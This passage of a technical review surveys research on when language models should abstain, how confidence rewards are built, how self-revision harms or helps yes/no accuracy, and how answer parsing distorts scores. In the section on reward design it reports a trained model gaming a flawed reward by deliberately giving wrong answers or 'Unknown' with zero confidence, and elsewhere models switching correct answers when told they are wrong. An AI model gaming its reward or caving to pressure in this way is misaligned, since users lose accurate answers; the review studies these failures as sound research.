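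In the other test, Moon showed each model its own earlier answer, stated the probability that it was correct, gave the scoring rule, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 80%, the model should answer when $t$ is 0.5 and abstain when $t$ is 0.9. If it is 40% or 95%, the model should make the same decision at both thresholds. Moon measured how much the decisions changed between thresholds, then subtracted the change in cases where they should stay the same from the change in cases where they should differ. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 small models averaged 0.037.

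Ignoring the threshold explains only part of that failure. Two of the four model families weighted their own P(True) about as heavily as the probability in the prompt, so they may not have taken the stated probability at face value. When Moon removed the question and the model's own answer and posed the choice in the abstract, the models applied the rule slightly better, and the average rose to 0.18.

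### Do larger models respond more?

There is some evidence that models can be told when to abstain. In three model families, Moon found that the larger model responded more when given the probability. Qwen3 14B scored 0.46 on that test, but raising $t$ from 0.5 to 0.9 increased its abstention on real questions by only 3.4 points. Moon also notes that the four leading models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment abstained more as $t$ rose.

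Kumaran and colleagues gave four larger models an instructed threshold between 0% and 100% on four-option questions. The models had to judge their confidence silently, then answer if it was above the threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and both the threshold and its earlier confidence had strong effects. But it didn't treat the two as equivalent. Leaving aside a small adjustment for difficulty, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when

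$$\text{threshold} = 1.80 \times \text{confidence} - 97.6$$

with both in per cent. At 80% confidence, this gives a threshold of about 46%, although a model following the instruction would answer at any threshold up to 80%. Told to use 75%, GPT-4o behaved as if the threshold were about 96%. It was far too cautious even at the lowest settings, abstaining on 47% of the questions when the threshold was 10%, a level that the preferred answer to a four-option question should always exceed. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it described abstaining as asking an all-knowing model for advice.

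The multiplier was 1.49 for an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma 3 27B. A multiplier of 1 would mean that the model gave confidence and threshold equal weight. Gemma hardly abstained under the prompt used for GPT-4o, so Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made it abstain most reliably at a threshold of 100%. Its result therefore doesn't show how it would behave with an ordinary prompt.

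Other large models hardly changed their behavior in response to the stakes. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* introduced RiskEval, a test that states a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer, against 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining. A penalty of 100 implies a confidence threshold of 0.99. Ten models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, still answered almost every question, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. These results may differ from Kumaran and colleagues' because RiskEval requires the model to work out the threshold from the penalty.

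### Payoffs and principles

*I-CALM* uses a prompt that asks the model to state its confidence, lists payoffs, and gives five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. It tested GPT-5 mini on about 14,000 trivia questions using prompts without the principles, in which a correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. In these tests, whether "I don't know" earned any points mattered far more than how many it earned.

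| Points for "I don't know" | Implied $t$ | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None mentioned | 0.5 | 84.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 68.8% |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 68.9% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 68.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 64.8% |

Mentioning a reward of 0.2 for "I don't know" lowered coverage by 16 percentage points, and raising the reward to 0.8 lowered it by only 4 more. Raising the penalty for an error from 1 to 100, with the reward at 0.4, had almost no effect. When "I don't know" earned 40 points and a correct answer earned 1, the model should never have answered, but it still answered about two-thirds of the questions it would have got right.

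The full prompt did improve which answers the model withheld. To measure this, the researchers asked the model for its best guess after each abstention. They then added the share of wrong answers that it withheld to the share of correct answers that it gave, and subtracted 1. Random abstention scores 0 on this measure. The full prompt scored 0.44, compared with 0.38 without the principles and 0.30 without the request for confidence, which made the model abstain on three-quarters of the questions. For Llama 3 8B, the full prompt was much more useful than just allowing "I don't know", which left the model answering 0.2% of the questions.

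The prompt made GPT-5 mini's abstention more selective but did not put the cut-off in the right place. Under the prompt's payoffs, the model averaged 0.34 points per question, less than the 0.40 it would have scored by always replying "I don't know". Its answers were 64.5% accurate, below the 70% needed for answering to score as well as abstaining. Choosing the same number of answers by highest stated confidence would have raised accuracy to 67.7%, still below 70%.

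### Applying the threshold outside the model

A program can decide when to abstain, instead of the model. Moon first required models to answer every question, then asked for P(True) in a new prompt, recalibrated it with isotonic regression, and released the answer only if the recalibrated probability exceeded $t$. Because the answers and confidences are fixed, raising $t$ can only reduce coverage. The table compares this method with the prompt that offered "I abstain", averaged over the 12 small models. The last column shows the difference in points per question, with 1 point for a correct answer, $t$ for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer.

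| $t$ | Coverage, model decides | Coverage, program decides | Accuracy, model decides | Accuracy, program decides | Gain from program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% | 0.067 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% | 0.004 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% | 0.006 |

The gain is clear only at $t = 0.5$, where the program answered many more questions. At $t = 0.75$, it is too small to distinguish from zero. Moon found no clear sign that the program chose better questions to answer when both methods answered the same number, so its advantage comes mainly from its moving cut-off.

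These results also depend on labelled questions from the same two datasets, TriviaQA and PopQA, which asks about many obscure people and works. When Moon fitted the recalibration on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, the program answered 29% of the questions at $t = 0.75$ and scored worse than always abstaining, and 0.071 points per question below the prompt with the extra line. When the recalibration was fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the program was too cautious but still beat that prompt by 0.104 points at $t = 0.5$. A correction fitted on easier questions is therefore dangerous, because it leaves the program overconfident on harder ones.

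Terven and colleagues' trained filter had the same problem. It is a copy of Qwen3 14B that learned to predict whether the original model's short answers were correct. On TriviaQA, averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, its coverage was 30.9%, against 20.2% for recalibrated P(True), and the error rate among the answers it released was 14.5%, against 23.0%. Most of the extra coverage came at 0.85, where recalibrated P(True) had released just two of 2,000 answers. On NQ-Open, the trained filter ranked answers much better than P(True), with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.65. But 43% of the answers it released there were wrong, which was too many for it to do better than always abstaining.

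In RiskEval, applying the threshold to stated confidence improved the scores of all ten models on the hardest questions. With penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5 mini's score, scaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. All ten models still scored below 0, so they would have done better by always abstaining. RiskEval argues that models often estimate their own uncertainty well but don't act on it. Its results suggest the models were also badly overconfident, since their expected calibration error on these questions was between 0.47 and 0.85.

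An external threshold should suit yes/no questions well, because a program can read P(yes) from the first reply instead of asking again. The correction has to be refitted for them, though. A model that knows nothing is almost always wrong on a short-answer question, so its confidence should map to nearly 0, but on a yes/no question it should map to 0.5.

### A reward that makes honest confidence pay

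The simplest way to make a reward for correct answers favour honest confidence is to subtract the squared error of the stated confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, compared this reward with many others. If $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

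$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

For an answer with probability $p$ of being correct, the average reward is

$$p - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

As with the Brier score, honest confidence ($c = p$) gives the highest average reward. That reward is $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be correct. With $p = 0.7$, its average reward is 0.49 if it states 70% confidence and 0.40 if it states 100%.

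This reward is closely related to Chow's rule. Imagine that after the model states its confidence, someone draws a threshold $t$ at random, and the model answers only if $c$ is above it. With the usual payoffs of 1 for a correct answer and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong one, and with low thresholds more likely than high ones (density $2(1-t)$), the average score for a correct answer is

$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 1 - (1-c)^2$$

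and for a wrong one it is

$$-\int_0^c 2t\,dt = -c^2$$

which are exactly the two values of $R$. Tan and colleagues prove that other choices of density also reward honesty, so a developer can emphasise the thresholds that matter. For yes/no questions these are the ones above 0.5, which carry only a quarter of the weight here.

If the squared error counts double in the reward, a model that states its true chance $p$ of being correct earns $p(2p-1)$ on average, which is negative when $p$ is below 0.5. The model then does better by giving a wrong answer on purpose with a stated confidence of 0, which earns 0. Tan and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions from documents, some of which they had removed. The table gives accuracy after training.

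| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The losses were proportionally largest on hard questions, as the formula predicts. In some cases, the model replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which is perfectly calibrated but useless. Doubling the squared error made almost no difference on one set of mathematics problems but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another.

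A yes/no question closes part of this loophole. If the model must say yes or no, it can't guarantee a wrong answer unless it knows the right one, and its preferred answer always has a $p$ of at least 0.5. But the loophole reopens if the scorer accepts "Unknown" and counts it as wrong. With correctness minus log loss, "Unknown" at a confidence of 0 scores higher than an honest answer whenever $p$ is below about 0.65. A reward based only on squared error has a different flaw, because it scores "yes" at 90% the same as "no" at 10% and so doesn't favor the answer the model thinks is right.

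### Models can't learn confidences they never state

Even a well-designed reward can act only on what the model produces during training. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that three models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses to mathematics problems, including the ones they got wrong. A model that almost never outputs "30%" is rarely rewarded for doing so when 30% is right. Wang and colleagues prove that the training signal for each confidence value shrinks proportionally as the model outputs that value less often.

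They therefore added a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem 50 times, and each attempt receives a target confidence halfway between the overall success rate and its own result (1 if correct, 0 if incorrect). If 30 attempts succeed, the target is 0.8 for the correct ones and 0.3 for the incorrect ones. Training uses equal numbers of examples for every target value. The model learns to copy the reasoning only from correct attempts, but learns the target confidence from all attempts.

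With the reward $R$, this extra step cut ECE on mathematics from 0.145 to 0.086 and raised AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86. On other subjects, ECE fell from 0.312 to 0.182, while AUROC rose only from 0.69 to 0.71. ECE and AUROC also improved with the four other training methods tested. Supervised fine-tuning alone improved ECE on other subjects but lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61. Moon failed more completely when training OLMo 3 7B to state its recalibrated confidence. In two of three runs, the model learned to give 29% as its confidence for about 99% of its answers.

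Wang and colleagues' targets would need to change for yes/no questions, because every wrong attempt gets a target below 0.5. This would teach the model to answer "yes" while stating that "no" is more likely. Training P(yes) towards the correct label would avoid this contradiction. The general problem should remain, because a model that always states 95% is never trained to state 60%.

### Training the decision to abstain

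Terven and colleagues rewarded the decision itself, using their version of Chow's payoffs. They trained Qwen3 14B with four methods, running each three times. Before training, the model answered 79% of the TriviaQA questions despite the threshold in its prompt and averaged −0.141 points. Afterwards, the four versions averaged between −0.027 and +0.009. Training improved the score greatly, but the recalibrated P(True) filter scored higher, at 0.024, without training the model, and the trained filter scored 0.042. The differences between the training methods varied too much from run to run to show which was best.

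Part of the difficulty may come from how the training method compares rewards. It generates several replies to a question and compares each reply's reward with the average of the others. At $t = 0.65$, the reward is $0.35$ for a correct answer and $-0.65$ for a wrong one. At $t = 0.85$, the rewards are $0.15$ and $-0.85$. They differ by 1 in both cases, so if every reply in the group is an answer, the threshold has no effect on what the model learns. The model can learn about the threshold only from groups that contain both answers and abstentions. Raising $t$ from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced coverage by just 2.0 points in the version trained on all thresholds, and by 2.2 points in a version whose reward ignored the stated threshold.

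Reinforcement learning can also lead models to abstain every time, as in work by Che and colleagues that Moon cites. In the earlier studies Moon surveys, models that were each trained for one fixed penalty did better than an external threshold when the penalty was high, but a single model trained to handle several penalties responded only weakly to them. A developer who knows the penalty for an error in advance may therefore have an easier task than one who wants a model to follow any threshold a user states.

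Supervised training on the right decisions was no more reliable in Moon's own experiment. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on TriviaQA questions with stated thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, teaching it to answer when its recalibrated P(True) was above the threshold and to say "I don't know" otherwise. It answered 31% of new questions at $t = 0.5$ but only 17% at the more lenient 0.3, which it hadn't seen in training. At 0.75, it answered 1%. On harder factual questions, it abstained every time at 0.75 and 0.9.

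Training on four thresholds instead of two largely fixed the order of coverage, which fell from 64% at a threshold of 0.3 to 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But at 0.75 the model still did no better than always abstaining, and its behaviour was fragile. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made it answer 93% of the questions at that threshold. The same training with two thresholds worked better on Qwen2.5 7B, which scored above zero at 0.75, although Moon ran that test only once.

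The choice of training examples matters even more for yes/no questions, because about half of all guesses are right. Training a model to answer the questions it got right and abstain on the rest would reward lucky guesses. Recalibrated confidence, which Moon used, is a better basis for training because a model with no useful information would get a target near 0.5 on every question.

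## What happens when a second pass revises the answer?

In a second pass, the model sees its own answer and reconsiders it. This can correct errors but also introduce new ones. On BoolQ, a second pass lowers the accuracy of most models that start above 80%, usually by less than a percentage point but sometimes by much more. It is also unclear what confidence to record when the answer changes.

### Harm, recovery and the break-even point

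Each question falls into one of four groups:

| | Final answer correct | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | Kept correct | Harmed |
| First answer wrong | Recovered | Still wrong |

The harm rate $h$ is the share of initially correct answers that the revision makes wrong. The recovery rate $r$ is the share of initially wrong answers that it makes correct. If the initial accuracy is $a$, revision spoils a share $ah$ of all answers and corrects a share $(1-a)r$, so

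$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-a)\,r - a\,h$$

Suppose the recovery rate is 20% and the harm rate is 5%. A model that starts at 73%, as in the 100-question example, gains 0.27 × 20 − 0.73 × 5 = 1.75 points. A model that starts at 90% loses 2.5 points, because it has few errors to correct and many correct answers to spoil. The change is zero when initial accuracy equals $r/(r+h)$, which is 80% here. If the model kept revising and the two rates stayed the same, its accuracy would approach 80%, whether it started above or below that level.

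Switching the answer to a yes/no question always makes a correct answer wrong or a wrong answer correct. The harm rate is therefore how often the model switches its correct answers, and the recovery rate is how often it switches its wrong ones. A model that switches at random has equal harm and recovery rates, so it loses accuracy if it starts above 50%. A second pass raises accuracy only if the recovery rate is more than $a/(1-a)$ times the harm rate, where $a$ is the accuracy before revision. That ratio is 2.7 at 73% accuracy and 9 at 90%.

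### Results on BoolQ

Zhang compared first and revised answers from 28 open models on BoolQ. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of them, by less than 1 point in 12 cases, and the median change across all 28 was −0.6 points. But Qwen2.5-7B fell from 80.8% to 72.3%, and Phi-4-reasoning from 84.1% to 74.5%. Devstral 2 fell from 91.4% to 30.5%, but accuracy that far below chance probably means that the parser couldn't read many of its replies.

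Two of Zhang's models show why the recovery rate alone is a poor guide:

| Model | Initial accuracy | Harmed | Recovered | Harm rate | Recovery rate | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 85.8% | 40 | 96 | 1.4% | 20.7% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.3% | 159 | 122 | 5.4% | 35.0% | 87% |

Llama corrected a larger share of its errors than Olmo did, but its accuracy fell by 1.1 points while Olmo's rose by 1.7, because Llama started above its break-even accuracy and Olmo started below its own.

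In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) followed every BoolQ answer with "Are you sure? Think and answer again." All seven models they tested lost accuracy. The recovery rates in the table are calculated from other numbers in the paper.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Harm rate | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.1% | 79.2% | 11% | 29% |
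| o1-preview | 83.6% | 78.7% | 13% | 37% |
| o1-mini | 78.3% | 74.1% | 16% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74.6% | 62.5% | 34% | 52% |
| Llama 3 8B | 70.4% | 50.1% | 58% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 49.2% | 59% | 68% |
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5% | 52.8% | 27% | 20% |

The two Llama 3 models switched most of their answers, right or wrong, and ended up about as accurate as a coin flip. Llama 2 switched its correct answers more often than its wrong ones. When the researchers repeated the request ten times, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its answer more than six times on 81% of the questions.

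"Are you sure?" and "You are wrong" produced similar patterns in how strongly each layer of Llama 3 8B favoured the correct answer over the wrong one. On a yes/no question, "You are wrong" implies that the other answer is correct, so a model that responds to both prompts in the same way will often switch answers.

Earlier results look more favourable to revision. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that eight of 11 models gained accuracy on BoolQ when asked the question again. But the models started between 58% and 81%, and several were initially no more accurate than if they had always answered "yes". GPT-4 Turbo had the highest initial accuracy and fell from 80.5% to 78.6%, because it changed 12.2% of its correct answers to wrong ones and corrected 40.6% of its wrong ones. At the same two rates, a model that started at 62.3%, as Llama 3 8B did, would have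 gained 7.7 points.

### Can a better prompt or training help?

A prompt that leads a model to correct more of its wrong answers usually also leads it to change more right answers to wrong ones. Yang and colleagues tried three prompts on Llama 3 8B. The last two columns of the table apply the formula to their BoolQ results, using the model's initial accuracy of 62.3%.

| Prompt | Harm rate | Recovery rate | Change in accuracy | Break-even accuracy |
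|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | 14.0% | 29.8% | +2.5 points | 68% |
| Encourage confidence | 3.9% | 8.9% | +0.9 points | 70% |
| Ask for errors | 45.4% | 62.3% | −4.8 points | 58% |

Encouraging confidence prevented most of the harm but also most of the corrections. At these rates, none of the prompts would help a model that starts at 80%.

Zhang tested five prompts on 11 models, using the same first answers each time. The prompts ranged from strongly encouraging the model to keep its answer to strongly encouraging it to change its answer, with a neutral request to double-check in the middle. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it the least. Zhang gives no uncertainty ranges for these averages.

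*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) found that a neutral prompt improved every model it tested when sampling was not random. Its tests included multiple-choice and multi-step short-answer questions, so this finding doesn't directly conflict with the result on BoolQ, where neutral wording seems to limit the harm from revision without making it worthwhile for most models.

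Training can improve both rates, but when there are only two possible answers, it can also teach a model to switch regardless of whether its first answer was right. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on examples in which the first answer was always wrong and the model had to correct it. On BoolQ, the model learned to switch about 99% of its answers, and its accuracy fell from 58.8% to 41.5%. The same kind of training on mathematics problems produced a harm rate of only 19.5%, because those problems have more than two possible answers. Mixing in examples where the first answer was correct solved the problem. Revision then raised BoolQ accuracy from 62.4% to 74.0%, with a harm rate of 16% and a recovery rate of 58%.

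### Tasks where revision works

Revision is more useful when an answer is easier to check than to find. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models on SAT, a task that asks for true or false values that satisfy a logical formula. These values can be very hard to find but are simple to check. Revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% without making any correct answer wrong, and raised Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 97% to 100%. On the multiple-choice part of a general reasoning test, the changes were smaller and less consistent, ranging from −1.3 to +5.8 points.

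Low initial accuracy also makes revision look better. On the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, Mistral Large first got 9.5% of the questions right. Revision made 63% of those correct answers wrong and corrected only 10% of the wrong ones, but accuracy still rose by 3 points. On a yes/no test, starting from the 50% that guessing would score, the same rates would lower accuracy by about 27 points. Gains on very hard multiple-choice tests are therefore no reason to expect gains on yes/no questions. Revision may work better on FOLIO and FLD conclusions, because a model can check a proof step by step, which it can't do with a fact recalled from memory.

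### Choosing which answers to revise

Zhang trained a program, called a gate, to predict from the first reply whether a second pass would help or harm. It used signals such as the model's confidence in "yes" or "no" and whether the parser had found an answer. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on BoolQ was 80.8% before revision. Revising every answer lowered it to 72.3%, while revising only those the gate selected raised it to 86.0%. The selected revisions included 276 corrections and 106 harmful changes.

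That result was unusually good. Across the 25 BoolQ runs with a full gate, the median gain over the first answers was 0.5 points. Zhang also calls the gate results exploratory, because the saved files aren't enough to confirm which settings produced each result or that the test questions weren't used to choose them. Earlier versions of the training program picked the gate's threshold on the same validation data they were given. If that happened here, the 86.0% is probably too high. The gate also needs labelled questions, and Zhang didn't test whether it works on a new task.

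On yes/no questions, a gate that decides when to revise should also be compared with recalibration on the same labelled questions. If the first reply's features show that an answer is probably wrong, a program can switch it without a second pass. Platt scaling does this when a model leans too far towards "yes" or "no". If the gate doesn't beat recalibration, its gain may come from the labels rather than from revision.

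### Telling a model that it was wrong

Some studies use the correct labels to decide which answers to revise, so revision never changes a correct answer to a wrong one. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), GPT-3.5's accuracy on one reasoning test rose from 75.8% to 89.7% when revision stopped as soon as the answer matched the label. Without the labels, one round of revision instead lowered it to 38.1%. Using labels this way on yes/no questions would be meaningless, since switching every wrong answer always gives 100% accuracy.

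*WAKENLLM* (Ling, Tang and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the study on abstention inflation, has the same problem. Ling, Tang and colleagues tried to turn mistaken "Unknown" answers into correct answers on FLD, FOLIO and two sets of school questions. In each of the four datasets, half of the items had the gold label Unknown. For each model, they selected items on which it had wrongly answered "Unknown", or had correctly answered "Unknown" but couldn't explain why. They then prompted it again in up to two stages, the second for items it still got wrong. In the shorter prompts, they told the model that it had made an error, and in the longer ones they added rules and questions to guide its reasoning.

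The table gives the percentage of selected items that ended with the correct label.

| Model | FLD | FOLIO | Science | Language arts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 25.2 | 50.4 | 21.6 | 27.1 |
| GPT-4o | 41.7 | 65.2 | 29.0 | 24.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.9 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 25.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 41.5 | 49.2 | 33.0 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.5 | 47.4 | 24.1 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.2 | 38.4 | 11.2 | 25.6 |

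Ling and colleagues treat these rates as a measure of untapped reasoning ability, but a model could reach high rates by elimination. If "Unknown" is wrong, the label must be True or False, and a guess is right half the time. If the model guesses True and learns that this is also wrong, only False remains. A model with no knowledge could therefore reach 100% accuracy on answerable items after two error messages.

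The rates also combine correct Unknown answers with correct True or False answers. When GPT-4o received the shorter prompts on FLD, 37.3% of the selected items became correct in the first stage. Items whose correct answer was Unknown accounted for 26.6 of those percentage points, and items whose correct answer was True or False accounted for the other 10.7.

Even with a prompt that never mentioned an error, the test would have been incomplete, because the model was never asked to revise its correct answers and so couldn't spoil them. A fair test would send the same neutral prompt for every item and report harm as well as recovery. The later experiments by Ling and colleagues demanded True or False, which still ruled out "Unknown". In the first version, repeating the same first-stage prompt left more than 95% of the unconverted items unchanged, so another attempt alone had almost no effect.

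### The confidence of a revised answer

If a pipeline keeps the old confidence after the second pass switches the answer, it wrongly applies that confidence to the opposite answer, as in the Sharks example. If "yes" at 0.9 becomes "no" at 0.9, the implied P(yes) falls from 0.9 to 0.1. Recording 0.1 for "no" would be consistent with the first reply, but it would ignore whatever the second pass found.

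If the harm and recovery rates are known, Bayes' rule gives a better estimate. Let $c$ be the probability that the first answer was correct. After a switch, the new answer is correct with probability

$$\frac{(1-c)\,r}{(1-c)\,r + c\,h}$$

With $c = 0.9$, $r = 0.20$ and $h = 0.05$, the probability that the new "no" is right is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.045) = 0.31, so the pipeline should keep "yes" and lower its confidence to 0.69. A switch is worth accepting only if $c$ is below $r/(r+h)$, the same 80% break-even point as before. This assumes that $r$ and $h$ are the same at every level of confidence, which an analyst would need to check on labelled questions.

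At these rates, the second pass would change about nine answers in the 100-question example. Accepting every change would raise the expected number of correct answers from 73 to 74.75. Rejecting only the changes in the top group, where 90% of the first answers were correct, would raise it to 75.75.

If the pipeline accepted every change and kept the old confidences, the changed answers would have an average confidence of 0.76 but an accuracy of only 60%. Overall expected calibration error (ECE) would still improve, from 0.07 to about 0.05, because revision would bring the accuracy of each overconfident group closer to its recorded confidence. Calibration on the changed answers therefore needs to be checked separately.

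### Measuring confidence again

The simplest solution is to ask for a new confidence estimate after the revision, but different measures can move in opposite directions. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B 200 short-answer trivia questions and compared four measures before and after a follow-up message. One message asked the model to answer again, and another told it that it was wrong and suggested a wrong answer. Two of the measures were likelihood, which is the average probability of the answer's tokens, and a probe, which is a small classifier that Tran trained on the model's internal activity to predict whether its first answers were correct.

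| Measure | Average change, asked again | Average change, wrong answer suggested | ECE, before and after suggestion | AUROC, before and after suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | −0.10 | −0.17 | 0.50, 0.38 | 0.56, 0.73 |
| Likelihood | +0.14 | +0.02 | 0.23, 0.41 | 0.85, 0.63 |
| Probe | +0.15 | −0.03 | 0.12, 0.26 | 0.85, 0.65 |
| P(True) | +0.01 | −0.26 | 0.22, 0.20 | 0.85, 0.86 |

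Asking the model again corrected none of the 81 wrong answers and made 5 of the 119 correct ones wrong. Accuracy barely changed, but stated confidence fell and likelihood rose. Likelihood probably rose because the model was repeating words already in the conversation. P(yes) taken from a second reply could be inflated in the same way, so it is safer to measure it in a fresh prompt.

After the wrong suggestion, only P(True) had about the same ECE and AUROC as before. When the model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one, P(True) fell by 0.85 on average, so the model had adopted an answer that was almost certainly false according to its own P(True). Checking P(True) before accepting a change could therefore prevent some of the harm. Stated confidence had a lower ECE after the suggestion, but it averaged only 0.10, while 44% of the answers were correct.

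The exact pattern is specific to Qwen2.5-7B. On four other models, P(True) also changed by less than 0.03 when Tran asked again, and likelihood rose in three of the four. Yes/no questions may give different results, because challenging one answer implies the other. On the trivia questions, a model told only "I think that's wrong" had to find another answer itself, and it changed 71 correct answers to wrong ones while correcting 12 wrong ones. When the challenge also named the right answer, the model corrected 65.

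Offering abstention may help even when asking again fixes nothing. In a third turn, Tran let the model abstain if it wasn't confident. It abstained on 94% of the questions it had got wrong twice and 62% of those it had got right twice. If its remaining correct answers stayed the same, accuracy on the answered questions would rise from 58% to about 90%, while coverage would fall to about 25%. With a penalty of 3 points for each error, the score on these 195 questions would rise from −129 to about +28.

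In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions, stated its confidence, judged whether each answer was correct, and then answered again. Accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first answers to 79.2% on the second. The model's stated confidence predicted which of its wrong answers it would reject, with an AUROC of 0.74, while token probabilities were no better than chance.

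Neither measure predicted which corrections would succeed. A classifier that used the model's internal activity just after the first answer did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.61. When the model replaced a wrong answer, the new one was correct only about a third of the time. On a yes/no question, however, replacing a wrong answer always gives the right one, so correction depends only on whether the model can detect the error.

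Gemma rejected 32% of its wrong answers and 2% of its correct ones. On a yes/no test with the same initial accuracy and the same two rates, switching every rejected answer would raise accuracy by about 6 percentage points. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the wrong answer to a yes/no question is often plausible. When Kumaran and colleagues showed Gemma wrong answers from other sources, it detected plausible ones much less reliably than unrelated ones.

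## How can parsing and relabelling change a score without changing the model's judgement?

Suppose the parser can't find a "yes" or "no" in 10 of the replies in the 100-question example, and 7 of those 10 give the right answer in other words. If unreadable replies count as wrong, measured accuracy is 66% instead of 73%. If a second pass makes the model repeat every answer in a form the parser can read, measured accuracy rises to 73%, although the model hasn't changed any answers. The formulas for revision would give a recovery rate of 7/34 = 21% and a harm rate of zero, which looks like successful self-correction.

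The score also depends on whether the evaluator counts an unreadable reply as an error or an abstention. The last column uses $t = 0.75$, where an error loses 3 points.

| Treatment of the 10 replies | Correct | Wrong | "Unknown" | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read correctly | 73 | 27 | 0 | −8 |
| Counted as wrong | 66 | 34 | 0 | −36 |
| Counted as "Unknown" | 66 | 24 | 10 | −6 |

Counting the 10 as wrong also doubles expected calibration error (ECE), from 0.07 to 0.14, if the evaluator keeps the model's confidence values for them. Counting them as "Unknown" gives the highest score, even though the model did not abstain on them.

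### Splitting a change in accuracy

Chen and colleagues split a change in accuracy exactly into one part for content and two for format. Take each of these as a share of all questions: $C_+$, where the parser reads both answers and the model goes from wrong to right; $C_-$, where it reads both and the model goes from right to wrong; $R$, where it reads only the final answer, which is right; and $L$, where it reads only the first answer, which was right. Then

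$$\text{change in accuracy} = \underbrace{C_+ - C_-}_{\text{content}} + \underbrace{R}_{\text{became readable}} - \underbrace{L}_{\text{became unreadable}}$$

Questions with two unreadable answers add nothing, because both count as wrong. In the invented case, $R$ is 0.07 and the other terms are zero.

The main study covers 29 combinations of model, task and prompt, using four Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters and Google's Gemma 4 12B. The tasks were mathematics, programming, multiple-choice and short-answer questions. None were yes/no questions, but the split is arithmetic, so it works for them too. These results, in percentage points, show how much the parts can differ. MMLU and ARC are multiple-choice tests.

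| Model and test | Total change | Content | Became readable | Became unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 9B, MMLU | +14.5 | +0.7 | +13.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 4B, MMLU | +10.5 | 0.0 | +10.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 2B, MMLU | +8.0 | −2.3 | +10.7 | −0.3 |
| Qwen 2B, ARC | −2.3 | −5.3 | +3.3 | −0.3 |
| Qwen 4B, TriviaQA | +3.3 | +3.0 | +0.3 | 0.0 |

Revision seemed to help Qwen 2B on MMLU, but when the parser could read both the original and revised answers, revision made the answer worse more often than better. On TriviaQA, by contrast, nearly all of the gain came from better answers.

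In 12 of the 29 combinations, the parser failed on at least 5% of the first answers. Across those 12, format effects were typically larger than content effects, with a median difference of 5.5 points ($p = 0.0017$), but the content effect was larger for Qwen 2B on ARC and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

The format effect can also determine whether revision appears to raise or lower accuracy. Chen and colleagues' first prompts had a bracketed placeholder where the answer should go, and some models copied the placeholder. The request to review also led to long replies that hit the length limit before reaching an answer. Revision lowered Qwen 2B's accuracy on MMLU by 5.3 points with these prompts, but raised it by 8.0 points with clearer prompts and a higher length limit. The researchers attribute such changes to format in all eight before-and-after comparisons, but their numbers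 don't support this for Qwen 0.8B on ARC, where the content effect changed by about 9 points and the format effect by about 4.

Parsing failures can also affect larger models' scores, since these models often write longer replies. Tencent's Hy3 gained 27.5 points on 153 MMLU questions, with a content effect of zero. The parser had failed on 49% of its first answers.

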